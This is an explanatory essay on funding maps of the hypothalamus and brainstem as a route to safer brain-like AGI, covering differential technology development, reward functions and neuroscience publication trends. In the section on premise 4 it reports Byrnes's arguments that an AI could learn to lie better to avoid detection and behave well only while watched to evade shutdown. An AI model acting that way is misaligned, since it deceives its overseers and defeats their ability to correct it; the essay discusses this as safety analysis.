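# Funding research on the hypothalamus and brainstem as a way to make brain-like AI safer

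## Background: innate drives, learning algorithms and the choice of what to speed up

The hypothalamus and brainstem, deep in the brain, keep an animal alive and supply many of its urges, such as those to eat, sleep, fight rivals and look after its young. Some AI safety researchers want governments and donors to fund detailed maps of the circuits in these regions. They care most about the circuits behind social drives, which are innate motivations that concern other individuals, such as sympathy, attachment or the wish for approval. They hope neuroscientists will understand those circuits before anyone works out how the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, learns. They worry about brain-like AGI, a hypothetical general AI that would use the same principles of learning and motivation as the human brain. Whoever builds one will have to decide what it cares about, and nobody today could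 specify compassion in a form that a machine could use.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research, made the case for connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring, in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023). The most concrete version of that case is *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, which Adam Marblestone and Andrew Payne wrote for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. They ask the US Congress for $150 million over five years to map the brain wiring of five small mammals with contrasting social instincts, including the pair-bonding prairie vole and the highly cooperative naked mole-rat. They disclose an interest, since one co-founded Convergent Research, which pioneered the kind of organisation they want Congress to fund, and the other runs E11 Bio, which develops brain-mapping technology. The money would go to a new organisation,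 which would use techniques that E11 Bio is developing.

### Delaying, hastening and reordering

The reasoning predates the proposal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named it "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks* (2002). Bostrom was pessimistic about bans because somebody will probably develop any technology that is feasible and promises large profits, and for some technologies a single breach of the ban would be fatal. But people can influence how fast technologies arrive and perhaps in what order, so he recommended slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up the beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". In biotechnology, that would mean developing vaccines, antiviral drugs and diagnostics ahead of biological weapons.

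Twenty years later, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues turned the idea into a principle for research funders and regulators in *Differential technology development* (2022). Their model is climate policy, where governments sped up low-emission energy because it could displace something harmful. They ask decision-makers to look at a whole portfolio of technologies, find the ones that lower the risk of others, and shift the relative timing. This requires being able to foresee what a technology will do and to change when it arrives, both of which they think are sometimes possible.

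In their forum summary of *Differential technology development*, the same researchers sort helpful technologies into three types. A safety technology modifies the risky technology itself, a defensive technology limits the damage without changing the risky technology, and a substitute delivers similar benefits with less risk. A reward system modelled on human sympathy, built into a brain-like AGI, would count as a safety technology. A map of a mouse's hypothalamus is further from being one, because it is knowledge rather than a device. The researchers do see merit in a broad definition of "technology" that includes methods and techniques, and the brain-mapping proposal needs a definition about that broad.

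A funder or government can delay the risky technology, speed up the protective one, or try to change which arrives first, regardless of when they arrive. These options are easy to confuse. The brain-mapping proposal would speed up research on drives in the hope of changing the order. Neither Byrnes nor the IFP authors ask anyone to stop studying the cortex, though Byrnes does hope that people learn how it works late.

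Speeding up one line of research has practical advantages over restricting another. Anders Sandberg, who worked on the 2022 paper, reviewed past technology bans in his own chapter, also called *Differential Technology Development*. He found that bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and in secret, when they badly want it and when many parties have a say. Research on cortical learning fits at least part of that description, because many laboratories in many countries pursue it, often for medical reasons. Speeding up research requires less agreement, since one willing funder is enough even if every other funder has wrongly turned the project down. However, this also means that one mistaken funder can start a harmful project. Sandberg also expects money to go furthest in understudied fields, where the first investigations yield the most, and remarks that an unglamorous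 subject is often a good sign.

Sandberg uses an alternative history to illustrate why the order in which technologies arrive matters. Nothing obvious required long sea voyages to come before vaccines. If vaccines had come first, we would still have both technologies today, but vaccines would have prevented the massive pandemics that followed European ships to the New World.

Spillover, as used here, is the extent to which money spent on drive circuits also speeds up knowledge of cortical learning or other AI capabilities. If a hypothetical grant programme brought an understanding of social drives forward by six years, but its microscopes and software also helped people who study the cortex to understand cortical learning two years sooner, safety researchers would gain a lead of four years, not six. Byrnes would count the two years as a loss in their own right, because an earlier understanding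 of the cortex leaves less time for alignment research.

All of this assumes that people can tell protective technologies from dangerous ones in advance. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, doubts that this is often easy. Ronald Reagan's "Star Wars" programme was meant to defend against missiles, but many analysts objected that a country safe from retaliation is more likely to strike first. Some people have told Nielsen that brain-computer interfaces are obviously protective, because they might help humans keep up with machines, while others have told him that they are obviously dangerous, because a company or a state could use them to control people. Bostrom's own 2002 paper listed superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting, partly because it might help contain the risks of nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would still class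 it that way.

Nielsen wants funders to re-evaluate each line of work regularly and to take independent opinions from diverse sources, but he does not conclude that they should give up on the idea. His advice is especially relevant to brain mapping, because a microscope that can image a hypothalamus can also image a cortex, and one of the IFP proposal's two authors develops such imaging for a living.

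### What a reward does and where it comes from

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a score. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, illustrate it with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself, at first more or less at random. After a decisive game, a short piece of code checks who delivered checkmate and gives the winner +1 and the loser −1. The program then adjusts its internal settings to make the kinds of choices that led to +1 more likely, and repeats the process over millions of games. Nobody tells it that a queen is worth more than a pawn, and it develops all its strategy from the scoring rule.

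That rule is the reward function, which decides how good or bad each outcome counts as. The learning algorithm is everything else in the program, and it uses those scores to improve play. The reward function can be changed without changing the learning algorithm. If the plus and minus were swapped and the rest of the program left alone, it would become superb at getting itself checkmated. Similarly, Byrnes notes in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026) that if the reward for MuZero, a similar game-playing system, were always zero, it would produce random outputs forever. It would not develop a worthwhile goal on its own.

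So there are two separate questions to ask about an animal. One is how a reward changes what the animal does next. Neuroscientists have made real progress on it, with help from a piece of mathematics called temporal-difference learning. In its simplest form, leaving out the usual discount for later rewards, it reads:

error = r + V(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward that has just arrived, V(now) is how much future reward the animal expected a moment ago, and V(next) is how much it expects from here on. If a rat expects nothing from a lever and receives a food pellet, the error is large and positive, which raises the reward it expects from the lever. After many pellets the rat expects the reward, and the error shrinks to zero. Marblestone recounts in *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, published in Asterisk, that some neurons that release dopamine, a signalling chemical, behave very much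 like this error term.

But the equation takes the reward r as given, and something has to compute it. In AlphaZero, a few lines of code do this. The rat's reward is much more complicated, because the same pellet is worth a lot to a starving animal and little to a full one, so some circuit has to combine the taste of the food with the state of the body. It is harder still to say what makes company rewarding after time alone. Byrnes complains that neuroscientists who are good at algorithms mostly study how rewards update the learner, whereas his main question is "how are the reward signals calculated in the first place". Marblestone sees the same imbalance in AI, where engineers have largely mastered network architectures and learning rules but the choice of training signal remains underexplored.

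### Byrnes's two subsystems

*Two subsystems*, the third part of Byrnes's *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, describes his model, which assigns the two jobs to different parts of the brain. One of the two, the learning subsystem, makes up more than 90 percent of the human brain by volume. It includes the cortex, the hippocampus (important for memory), the cerebellum, and the striatum, which helps to select actions. In the model, these parts start without useful content and their early outputs are close to random. With experience, they become able to plan a journey or hold a conversation.

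The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, takes up the remaining tenth or less. Evolution determined its contents in advance. Byrnes compares it to what programmers call "business logic", such as the rules in a tax program for which form to attach in California and which in Texas. No simple principle generates such rules, so programmers have to add them one at a time. In his biological example, when the body runs short of food, the steering subsystem produces hunger, starts rewarding the cortex for getting food, reduces fertility and growth, and dulls pain.

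On this account, a squirrel learns to bury nuts and a human learns to seek status largely because their steering subsystems reward different things, while their learning algorithms are roughly alike. The steering subsystem can also trigger behavior without any learning, which is useful when an animal could die before it learned by trial and error. For example, mice apparently have a brainstem circuit that detects an expanding dark shape overhead, such as a diving bird, and connects directly to a circuit for running away.

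In this model, the steering subsystem has no direct access to learned concepts, which matters a good deal for the proposal. The subsystem can respond directly to sweetness or a looming shadow, but not to the concept of debt or popularity, so a social drive needs some way for learned ideas to reach innate circuits.

Byrnes rejects the "triune brain" theory of the 1960s, in which a clever modern outer layer surrounds a primitive reptilian core, though his own split can sound similar. He points out that even the earliest vertebrates had forerunners of both subsystems, so neither is the "new" one. He also traces the desire for justice to the steering subsystem, along with basic urges such as the desire to eat.

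This division of the brain remains a model. Chen and Macosko, who study brain cells at the Broad Institute, adopt the same division based on cell-type data, but add a region called the pallidum to the steering side. Marblestone, who is sympathetic to the theory, calls it "far from validated in its details". Many evolutionary psychologists would probably deny that the cortex starts out empty.

### The hypothalamus and brainstem

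Every vertebrate has a hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, below the thalamus and just above the pituitary gland. The brainstem connects the rest of the brain to the spinal cord and consists, from top to bottom, of the midbrain, the pons and the medulla. Its upper part handles responses to stress, pain and arousal, and its lower part controls circulation and breathing, according to the medical review *Heart-brain axis pathophysiological understanding and clinical impact*.

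*Behavioral change*, a review of how the brain alters habits, says the hypothalamus plays a role in hunger, thirst, sexual desire, body temperature and the daily cycle of sleep and waking, and controls the pituitary and so the body's hormones. Quite small groups of cells handle some of these functions. For example, *The parasubthalamic nucleus refeeding ensemble delays feeding initiation and hastens water drinking* notes that in the median preoptic nucleus, excitatory neurons promote drinking and inhibitory neurons suppress it. The same paper describes connections from the hypothalamus to midbrain systems that encode reward, which is the sort of link a reward function would need.

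AI safety researchers are interested in the social functions, for which the evidence comes mostly from rodents. In optogenetics, experimenters make a chosen group of neurons sensitive to light and then use light to switch it on in a living animal. *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state* summarises evidence that switching on particular groups of hypothalamic neurons evokes particular innate behaviours, and that the natural behaviours depend on those groups, as shown by destroying or silencing them. Together, these results are much stronger evidence of cause and effect than recordings of brain activity during a fight would be alone.

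Parenting follows a similar pattern, but the drive to care for young evidently varies with the animal's own condition. Cao, Ammari and colleagues (2025), in *Integration of hunger and hormonal state gates infant-directed aggression*, traced how hunger and the stage of the reproductive cycle act together on one hypothalamic area, the medial preoptic area, to shape how a female mouse treats pups, and can tip her towards attacking them. Anyone who hopes to copy such a drive would also have to copy the effects of these states, or decide which to leave out.

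It is uncertain how far this applies to people. Chen and Macosko cite isolated case studies in which electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus brought on despair, shame or extreme generosity in patients. Byrnes himself has "serious concerns" that human social drives may differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees.

### Atlases, connectomes and neuropeptides

Researchers can use three main kinds of map to study how these regions work. One is the cell atlas, a catalogue of the cell types in a tissue. To make an atlas, researchers measure which genes are active in each of many cells, then group cells with similar patterns. With newer methods, they also record where in the tissue each type sits.

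A connectome is a map of the connections between neurons, detailed enough to show single synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another. IFP wants five connectomes and points out that no one has yet mapped the full reward circuitry of any mammal.

Wiring diagrams leave out neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that neurons release as signals. They often act slowly and on cells that the releasing neuron does not touch. Researchers look for the neurons that make each neuropeptide and the cells that carry its receptors. Oxytocin is the best known. *Cell Type-Specific Hormonal Signaling Configures Hypothalamic Circuits for Parenting* describes neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that influence maternal behaviour partly through direct connections to oxytocin cells. It also describes neurons, marked by the neuropeptide urocortin 3, that play a part in virgin males' attacks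 on pups. Byrnes would like connectomes of the hypothalamus and brainstem to include data on neuropeptides and their receptors, but expects that working out what the circuits do would still take a great deal of interpretation and follow-up experiments.

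## Why the order of discovery might matter for safety

A map of the hypothalamus, with or without its neuropeptides, would make AI safer only if several other things are also true. Byrnes has argued for them over several years of posts. Laid out as a numbered argument, his case looks like this:

1. The cortex, together with a few connected regions, runs a powerful general learning algorithm that nobody yet understands.
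2. Somebody will eventually copy that algorithm from the brain, or reinvent something similar, and build AGI with it.
3. An AGI of that kind will need a reward function.
4. If its builders choose a bad reward function, the AGI will not care whether people live or die.
5. Human social drives are a working example of a reward function that makes a learner care about others, at least some of the time.
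6. So it is better to understand the social drives before anyone understands the cortex.

Premises 1 to 5 are not equally secure, and the damage to the conclusion depends on which one is false.

### What depends on each premise

If evolution gave the cortex many specialised mechanisms rather than one general algorithm, engineers would have no single thing to copy, and brain-like AGI would probably be a long way off. Some of what makes people kind might also lie in the cortex, where a map of the hypothalamus would miss it.

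If nobody builds a brain-like AGI, because it proves too hard or because another kind of AGI is developed first, the maps will lose most of their safety value, though they will still be useful in medicine. Byrnes would be glad if nobody built one. He compares himself to people who work on earthquake safety, who prepare for earthquakes without wanting them to happen.

Some people reject the need for a reward function. Byrnes mentions in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* that a senior funder of AI safety work told him that desires such as friendship and justice come purely from reason. If so, a clever enough AGI could reason its way to decency without anyone mapping the hypothalamus and brainstem. Byrnes answers with David Hume's point that facts about how the world is cannot establish how it ought to be. A cortex without a steering subsystem could learn to predict what it will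 see and hear next, but it would have no reason to prefer one outcome to another.

The worry depends mostly on premise 4. If almost any sensible reward function produced a friendly AGI, engineers could find one by trial and error. Byrnes (2025), in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, hints at why he thinks they can't. A rule that punishes an AI for lying can only respond to the lies that somebody detects, so in practice it punishes getting caught, and an AI can avoid the punishment by becoming a better liar.

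Trial and error works today. A researcher trains an agent, watches what it does, and if it misbehaves, switches it off, changes the reward and tries again. Byrnes expects this routine to keep producing better demonstrations and bigger profits for quite a while, but he thinks it will stop working once an agent plans well enough to anticipate being switched off. Such an agent could plan around its programmers' interference, for example by behaving well for as long as they are watching.

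Byrnes doubts that good early training could make up for a poor reward function, because a brain-like AGI would keep learning after deployment. Similarly, parents often succeed in shaping a child's habits at home, but years later the grown child may have dropped many of them for others that suit their new life better. The reward function would stay with the AGI in the real world, so Byrnes would rather get that right than rely on early training.

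Premise 5 brings in neuroscience. Byrnes says in a companion post, *Reward Function Design*, that human social instincts "seem to be an existence proof" that some reward functions do not produce ruthless power-seekers. But if people are kind mainly because of their upbringing and the institutions around them, the innate circuits are a much less useful model. Byrnes himself has doubts about whether these instincts would work as well in a machine.

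Even if all five premises hold, the order might not matter much. Neuroscientists might work out the social drives within months of working out the cortex. Engineers might also design a good reward function without any help from biology, which is why Byrnes recommends "reward function design" as a separate research field alongside the study of human instincts. Someone would still have to persuade the builders to use the result.

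### The two races

In his 2023 case for connectomics, Byrnes describes two races, and in both he hopes that the understanding of the cortex comes late.

Byrnes wants researchers to understand the drive circuits before the cortex, ideally long before. Otherwise, people would be experimenting with algorithms capable of AGI without knowing how to give them a drive towards compassion, and he fears we are heading that way. He also thinks the cortex is easier to understand, regardless of where researchers put their effort. Its structure is much the same throughout, whereas the hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of idiosyncratic circuits that each need separate study.

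Byrnes would also prefer that people understand the cortex later rather than sooner, whatever happens with the drives, because this would leave more time for alignment research. He considered that a delay makes it more likely that AGI will first come from some unrelated kind of AI, but this did not sway him much either way. Nor did other things that might change in the meantime, such as relations between the great powers, computer security, the price of chips or the risk of an engineered pandemic.

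Suppose that, without extra funding, neuroscientists would understand the cortex in 2040 and the social drives in 2045. A programme that brought the drives forward to 2035 and left the cortex date unchanged would put the drives first by five years without reducing the time available for other approaches to alignment. If the programme instead brought the drives forward to 2033 and the cortex forward to 2037, the drives would still come first, by four years, but researchers working on every other approach would have three fewer years. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much understanding the social drives is worth compared with three years of other safety research, and nobody has a reliable way to compare them.

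Byrnes thinks the brain-mapping proposal mostly escapes this problem, since he expects wiring diagrams to reveal little about how the cortex learns. But his preferred order of discovery also depends on how far large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can go. When he wrote the post, he expected them to level off before they could radically transform the world. If they lead to AGI first, alignment researchers won't have gained any time from the cortex remaining a mystery until 2060.

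### Does the cortex learn from scratch?

Byrnes thinks the cortex starts out empty except for an inherited learning algorithm and a rough layout, a view he calls "learning from scratch". In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* he lists who agrees and who doesn't, though he admits the list is a caricature.

Byrnes counts Randall O'Reilly, a computational neuroscientist, among those who agree with him. O'Reilly endorsed the idea that the cortex learns from scratch in an interview. O'Reilly cites 1991 work by John Morton and Mark Johnson, who proposed that a mechanism outside the cortex makes newborns turn towards faces, giving the cortex plenty of faces to learn from. Byrnes thinks that Jeff Hawkins and Dileep George, who both build theories of intelligence around the cortex, would probably agree with most of his hypothesis too. The closest match he has found is *Beyond Evolutionary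 Psychology* (2017), a book in which George Ellis and Mark Solms divide the brain into "hard-wired" and "soft-wired" domains along nearly the same boundary.

Byrnes's opponents include the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker. They hold that evolution gave the mind many specialised modules, a view Pinker defends in *The Blank Slate*. Cosmides and Tooby are best known for claiming that people inherit an ability to spot cheats. Byrnes thinks Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist who models thought as a kind of computer program, would probably disagree with him too. Anyone who talks of "evolutionary pretraining", the idea that a newborn's cortex resembles a neural network already trained on something else, would probably also disagree.

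Showing that experience changes the cortex doesn't settle whether it has inherited modules. Most brain tissue changes with experience, including the parts that Byrnes considers innate. He compares this to a video game, which constantly updates a player's health and inventory without learning anything. Advocates of modules can accept any amount of change in the cortex, because an inherited module could also adjust itself through use.

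Evidence from infants is hard to interpret for a similar reason. A baby who follows an adult's gaze at an early age may have learned to do so without an inherited gaze module. Marblestone, in Asterisk, describes a 2012 computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman that learns to follow gaze from much simpler innate parts. The model starts with an innate detector for one thing setting another in motion. The mover is usually a hand, so the detector gives the learner examples of hands. If the infant also has an innate face detector, which draws attention to the eyes, it can then work out where people are looking by assuming that eyes tend to point towards hands. The model shows that a few crude innate cues and a general learner *could* produce an ability that looks built in, but not that babies acquire it this way.

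Marblestone agrees with Byrnes, partly because the cortex looks similar from one area to the next and partly because cell types vary much more in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Both facts fit a general learning system trained by complicated innate circuits. They are weaker evidence that the cortex starts without innate knowledge, since two areas could have the same kinds of cell but different innate connections.

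The proposal could survive even if the cortex holds some inherited social knowledge. Evolutionary psychologists can accept that the hypothalamus contains drives, and the rodent experiments on aggression and parenting do not depend on a blank cortex. But a map of the drive circuits would then be an incomplete guide to reproducing compassion, and copying the cortex would take longer. The worst case for the proposal is that the cortex supplies much of our concern for others, yet its general learning ability is easy to copy on its own. An engineer who copied only the learning algorithm and the drives would then leave out much of what produces that concern, possibly without noticing.

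### Will anyone build brain-like AGI?

Byrnes points out that human brains are the only known example of general intelligence. A person can learn to drive a car in about 30 hours, with little instruction, using a brain that evolved long before cars existed. By his rough count, teaching a machine to drive took dozens of experts, 15 years and five billion dollars. He expects people to keep looking for whatever the brain does differently, because it is valuable.

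According to *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, the prominent AI researchers Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton and David Silver share his expectation that the field will return to agents that learn by reinforcement, like the game-playing programs of the 2010s. One can expect this without accepting his account of the hypothalamus.

In January 2026, Byrnes expected superintelligent brain-like AGI, meaning AGI that far surpasses human abilities, to arrive in 5 to 25 years. He added that it might take more than 25 years, or fewer than 5, "who knows".

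He was firmer about language models, which he guessed would plateau before they reached AGI. In his view, they get their abilities overwhelmingly from imitating human text, which makes them fairly good at following instructions in a common-sense way but stops them from working out things far beyond what humans already know, as human societies have done. He proposed testing whether a model could found a company and build it up over several years to a billion dollars in annual revenue, with no human help. He thought the models of the time fell "wildly, comically short" of that, however well they did on exam questions.

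By June 2026 he regretted the word "plateau", because chess programs get better every year and nobody expects them to take over the world. He now says that language models may keep improving at some things but will always be bad at other very important ones, including inventing a new kind of AI. He expects them to help with that work as good software tools do, while people do the main intellectual work. His forecast also covers models that companies train further by reinforcement on tasks with checkable answers.

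This position is easier to defend than predicting a plateau, because no single impressive result can refute it. But people can still check its claim about AI research.

### The evidence from late 2026

Some of the strongest evidence against Byrnes comes from mathematics. On 20 November, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a broader version of a conjecture Bernhard Riemann made in 1859. The proof fills 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It is hard to see how a system confined to what humans already know could have found it.

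Byrnes could reply that a proof is a well-defined target, unlike the question of what kind of AI to invent next. The philosopher Toby Ord made a similar point shortly before the Riemann proof, when he saw "very little evidence" that AI systems can ask powerful questions or discover new fields of mathematics.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) quotes Ord and largely grants the point, but thinks it matters less for AI research. Mathematicians want to understand things, and settling conjectures is only part of that. AI companies mostly want to know which changes make a model smarter or cheaper to train, and they can find out by trying them. Patel's example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which researchers published in 2017. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented it two years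 earlier, and several of them had already identified its main ingredient. If a new kind of AI can sometimes be found by connecting existing ideas and testing them persistently, current models may be well suited to finding one.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic for 11 weeks from August to October 2026, with access to internal data and interviews with roughly 15 employees. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of this acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year.

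The factor of two is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders also can't examine most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Faster progress on well-defined tasks is compatible with Byrnes's view, since good tools speed up research too, but the word "tools" begins to understate AI's role if it really accounts for most of a doubling in a leading laboratory's pace.

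Patel used to be closer to Byrnes's view. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he expected AGI "in the next decade or two" and recommended one of Byrnes's posts on why companies were not using AI more widely. Eleven months later, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he still holds that language models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive because of it, but he expects automated AI researchers to fix that.

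Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is less convinced. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would leave AI more competent than any human expert. His median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil doubts that better software alone can sustain an intelligence explosion. In the scenario he questions, AI systems keep finding more efficient ways to use a fixed supply of chips, and each improvement helps them find the next, until they make ten years of progress in six months. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who took part in the same discussion, puts the chance of an explosion before 2029 above 50 percent.

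Byrnes gave a range for *brain-like* superintelligence, while Patel, Erdil and Kokotajlo are forecasting AI of any design. Which forecast is right matters a lot for a mapping project. If Congress funded the five-year IFP programme from the start of 2027, the maps would be finished at the start of 2032, and neuroscientists would then have to interpret them. They would have eight years to do that if Erdil's median is right, but if Patel is right, the maps would arrive two years after AI had matched the best human experts in every field.

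### If language models are enough

Many AI researchers think that large enough language models may not need to keep learning as a brain does, or to have an explicit model of the world built into their design. If those researchers are right, Marblestone writes in Asterisk, Byrnes's model of the brain "doesn't have much to tell us about AI safety". This concession deserves some weight because Marblestone has a stake in the brain-mapping proposal.

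Byrnes's partial reply is that reward functions matter for any AGI that learns by reinforcement, whether or not it resembles a brain. Companies already use reinforcement to train language models after the imitation stage. One commenter on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* extended Byrnes's complaint to these models, saying that people use rewards to align them and expect to do so more, yet there is hardly a field devoted to designing rewards.

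This reply supports research on reward design more than it supports mapping the brain. A brain's innate circuits have no direct access to learned concepts such as "friend" or "embarrassed". A language model has already learned those concepts from human writing, so its engineers can describe what they want in words and have a second model grade the results. They may get the grading badly wrong, but it isn't obvious that a map of a vole's hypothalamus would help them fix it. Byrnes insists that language models and brain-like AGI are profoundly different kinds of algorithm, and that safety lessons from one don't carry over to the other. He means this as a warning to people who feel reassured by well-behaved chatbots, but it also limits how much studying the brain could help make chatbots safer.

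Another commenter on the same post doubted that any single score could control a very capable AI, because a strong optimiser tends to push any score to an extreme. Biology may suggest an alternative, even for systems that are nothing like a brain. In IBM's *Pioneering reinforcement learning researcher contemplates AI's future*, Andrew Barto, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, favours systems with several reward signals and remarks that different parts of the brain probably receive different ones. Engineers can try that without waiting for a connectome, though a detailed example of how an animal balances its drives might help them avoid some mistakes.

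Language models might also matter mainly as the inventors of whatever replaces them. Kokotajlo expects that once companies have automated AI research, the present limitations will disappear fairly quickly, leaving systems that learn flexibly from all sorts of experience. Those systems could be much more like the AGI that Byrnes worries about than like a chatbot. Byrnes says that whether humans or older AIs invent the new design affects the timing but makes little difference to the alignment problem. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be automated in 2027. If he is right, the builders could need a good reward function years before anyone has finished mapping the circuits meant to inspire it.

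## How much money and effort goes to each part of the brain

Byrnes thinks very few of the researchers best suited to finding the brain's reward function are looking for it. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, he says that "almost 100%" of the best researchers with a knack for AI and algorithms focus on the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. He adds that the only parts of the hypothalamus and brainstem they care about are the tiny spots that connect directly to the learning circuits, such as the ventral tegmental area, which releases dopamine.

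That figure is Byrnes's impression from reading many neuroscience papers. Nobody keeps a list of neuroscientists with a knack for algorithms, so nobody can say what share of them study the hypothalamus. Some certainly do. For example, the researchers who found a line attractor in the mouse hypothalamus used the mathematics of dynamical systems to describe how an aggressive state can persist.

Papers, conference submissions and grants are easier to count. They show where neuroscientists of all kinds put their effort, which is close to what Byrnes was talking about but not the same.

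### Papers by brain region

*Trend analysis*, from the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, ranks brain regions by the number of papers that have them as a key term. The site's staff had a language model pick out up to ten key terms from the title and abstract of each of about 346,000 papers published in neuroscience journals from 1975 through 2024 (*Methods for ‘State of Neuroscience 2025’ interactive map*, 2025).

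The hippocampus has the most papers, with 18,915, followed by the frontal cortex with 7,904 and the striatum with 5,567. The hypothalamus is thirteenth with 2,600, just ahead of the auditory cortex.

The ratio of research on Byrnes's learning subsystem to research on his steering subsystem depends on what one compares. Fifteen of the top 20 terms belong to the learning subsystem: nine for the cortex and its areas, three for the hippocampus and its parts, two for the striatum, and one for the cerebellum. Together they have 67,907 mentions, counting a paper more than once if it has several of these terms. Three terms belong to the steering subsystem: the hypothalamus and two parts of the midbrain, the colliculus and the substantia nigra. The amygdala and the basal ganglia do not fit neatly into either subsystem, so the ratios below leave them out.

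| Comparison | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|
| Frontal cortex to hypothalamus | 3 to 1 |
| Hippocampus to hypothalamus | 7 to 1 |
| All 15 learning terms to hypothalamus, colliculus and substantia nigra | 8 to 1 |
| All 15 learning terms to hypothalamus and colliculus | 13 to 1 |
| All 15 learning terms to hypothalamus alone | 26 to 1 |

There is a case for excluding the substantia nigra, because many researchers study it for its role in Parkinson's disease rather than to understand drives. But someone could make the imbalance look large by choosing the last row, or small by choosing the first, without misreporting any numbers.

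Counting papers by region name can also undercount the hypothalamus, because researchers often name one of its many small clusters of cells without naming the region. The Transmitter's *Semantic trend map*, which covers the 500 most common topics, has eight such terms besides "hypothalamus", including the arcuate nucleus (important for hunger), the suprachiasmatic nucleus (the body's main clock) and the medial preoptic area (important for parenting). Each of the eight must have fewer than 2,222 papers, the number for the motor cortex in twentieth place. If all eight had just missed the top 20, the hypothalamus would have about 20,000 mentions, slightly more than the term "hippocampus". The true total is surely much lower. A fair comparison would also have to add the cortex's smaller terms outside the top 20, such as the insula and the orbitofrontal cortex.

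The Transmitter also left out general journals such as Nature and Science, and counted a paper only if the region was one of its main topics, according to its *FAQ for ‘State of Neuroscience 2025’ interactive map* (2025). Leaving out journals that also cover other fields probably lowers the count for the hypothalamus more than for the cortex, because a lot of hormone research appears in endocrinology journals. A search of Web of Science, which covers all the sciences, found 35,919 publications on the hypothalamus between 1980 and 2020, nearly 14 times The Transmitter's figure. The same database was adding more than 100,000 brain-related documents a year as of 2023, according to *Worldwide Trends in Brain Research*, so The Transmitter's fifty-year sample is equal to less than four years of current output.

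The hypothalamus was a popular topic in the 1970s and 1980s but has become less popular since, according to The Transmitter's *Putting 50 years of neuroscience on the map* (2025). Its share of recent papers is therefore probably smaller than its share of the fifty-year total. Of the ten brain regions and structures whose share of papers grew most in the past five years, seven are in the cortex and none is in the hypothalamus or brainstem.

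### What the papers are about

A paper can be about the hippocampus without covering how the hippocampus learns. Alzheimer's disease appeared in 6.2 percent of the 2024 abstracts that The Transmitter reviewed, and Parkinson's disease in 4.7 percent. *The evolving landscape of neuroscience* sorted 461,316 papers from 1999 to 2023 into 175 clusters by the similarity of their abstracts. Fourteen of the clusters are about Alzheimer's and nine are about Parkinson's. Alzheimer's damages the hippocampus and cortex, and Parkinson's disrupts the striatum, so these diseases add many papers to the total for the parts of the brain that learn, but few of those papers would help anyone build AGI.

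This weakens the most alarming reading of the ratios. Even if neuroscientists publish eight times as much on the learning subsystem as on the steering subsystem, they may not be working eight times as hard on the question Byrnes would like answered late, because some of that work may be on other topics, such as protein deposits.

A simple count also gives every paper the same weight, though some are more useful than others. Byrnes would "happily trade away 20 fMRI papers for one neural tracer paper". Functional MRI (fMRI) measures changes in blood flow to show roughly which brain areas are active while a person does something. A tracer study follows the fibres from one group of neurons to see where they go. Someone trying to work out what a drive circuit computes may learn more from a few dozen tracer papers than from hundreds of fMRI papers.

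### Hunger, sleep, pain and stress

Research on the hypothalamus and brainstem also receives medical funding. Byrnes acknowledges that data on the hypothalamic circuits for hunger is abundant because obesity is so common. Governments also fund research on the causes of poor sleep, chronic pain, harmful stress responses and infertility.

Conference submissions give some idea of how much work this adds up to. In August 2020, a GitHub user named titipata (2020) posted a list of submissions by subtopic to what appears to be the annual meeting of the Society for Neuroscience, though without saying which year's. Adding up the subtopics gives these totals:

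| Topic | Submissions |
|---|---|
| Pain | 434 |
| Stress | 299 |
| Sleep and daily rhythms | 150 |
| Feeding and thirst | 110 |
| Hormone systems, including reproductive hormones | 82 |
| Sexual, parental, social, defensive and aggressive behaviour | 90 |
| Vision | 460 |
| Hippocampal circuits, navigation and place cells | 200 |

The first five rows total 1,075 submissions, more than twice as many as vision. This is evidence against the claim that neuroscientists ignore the body's basic needs.

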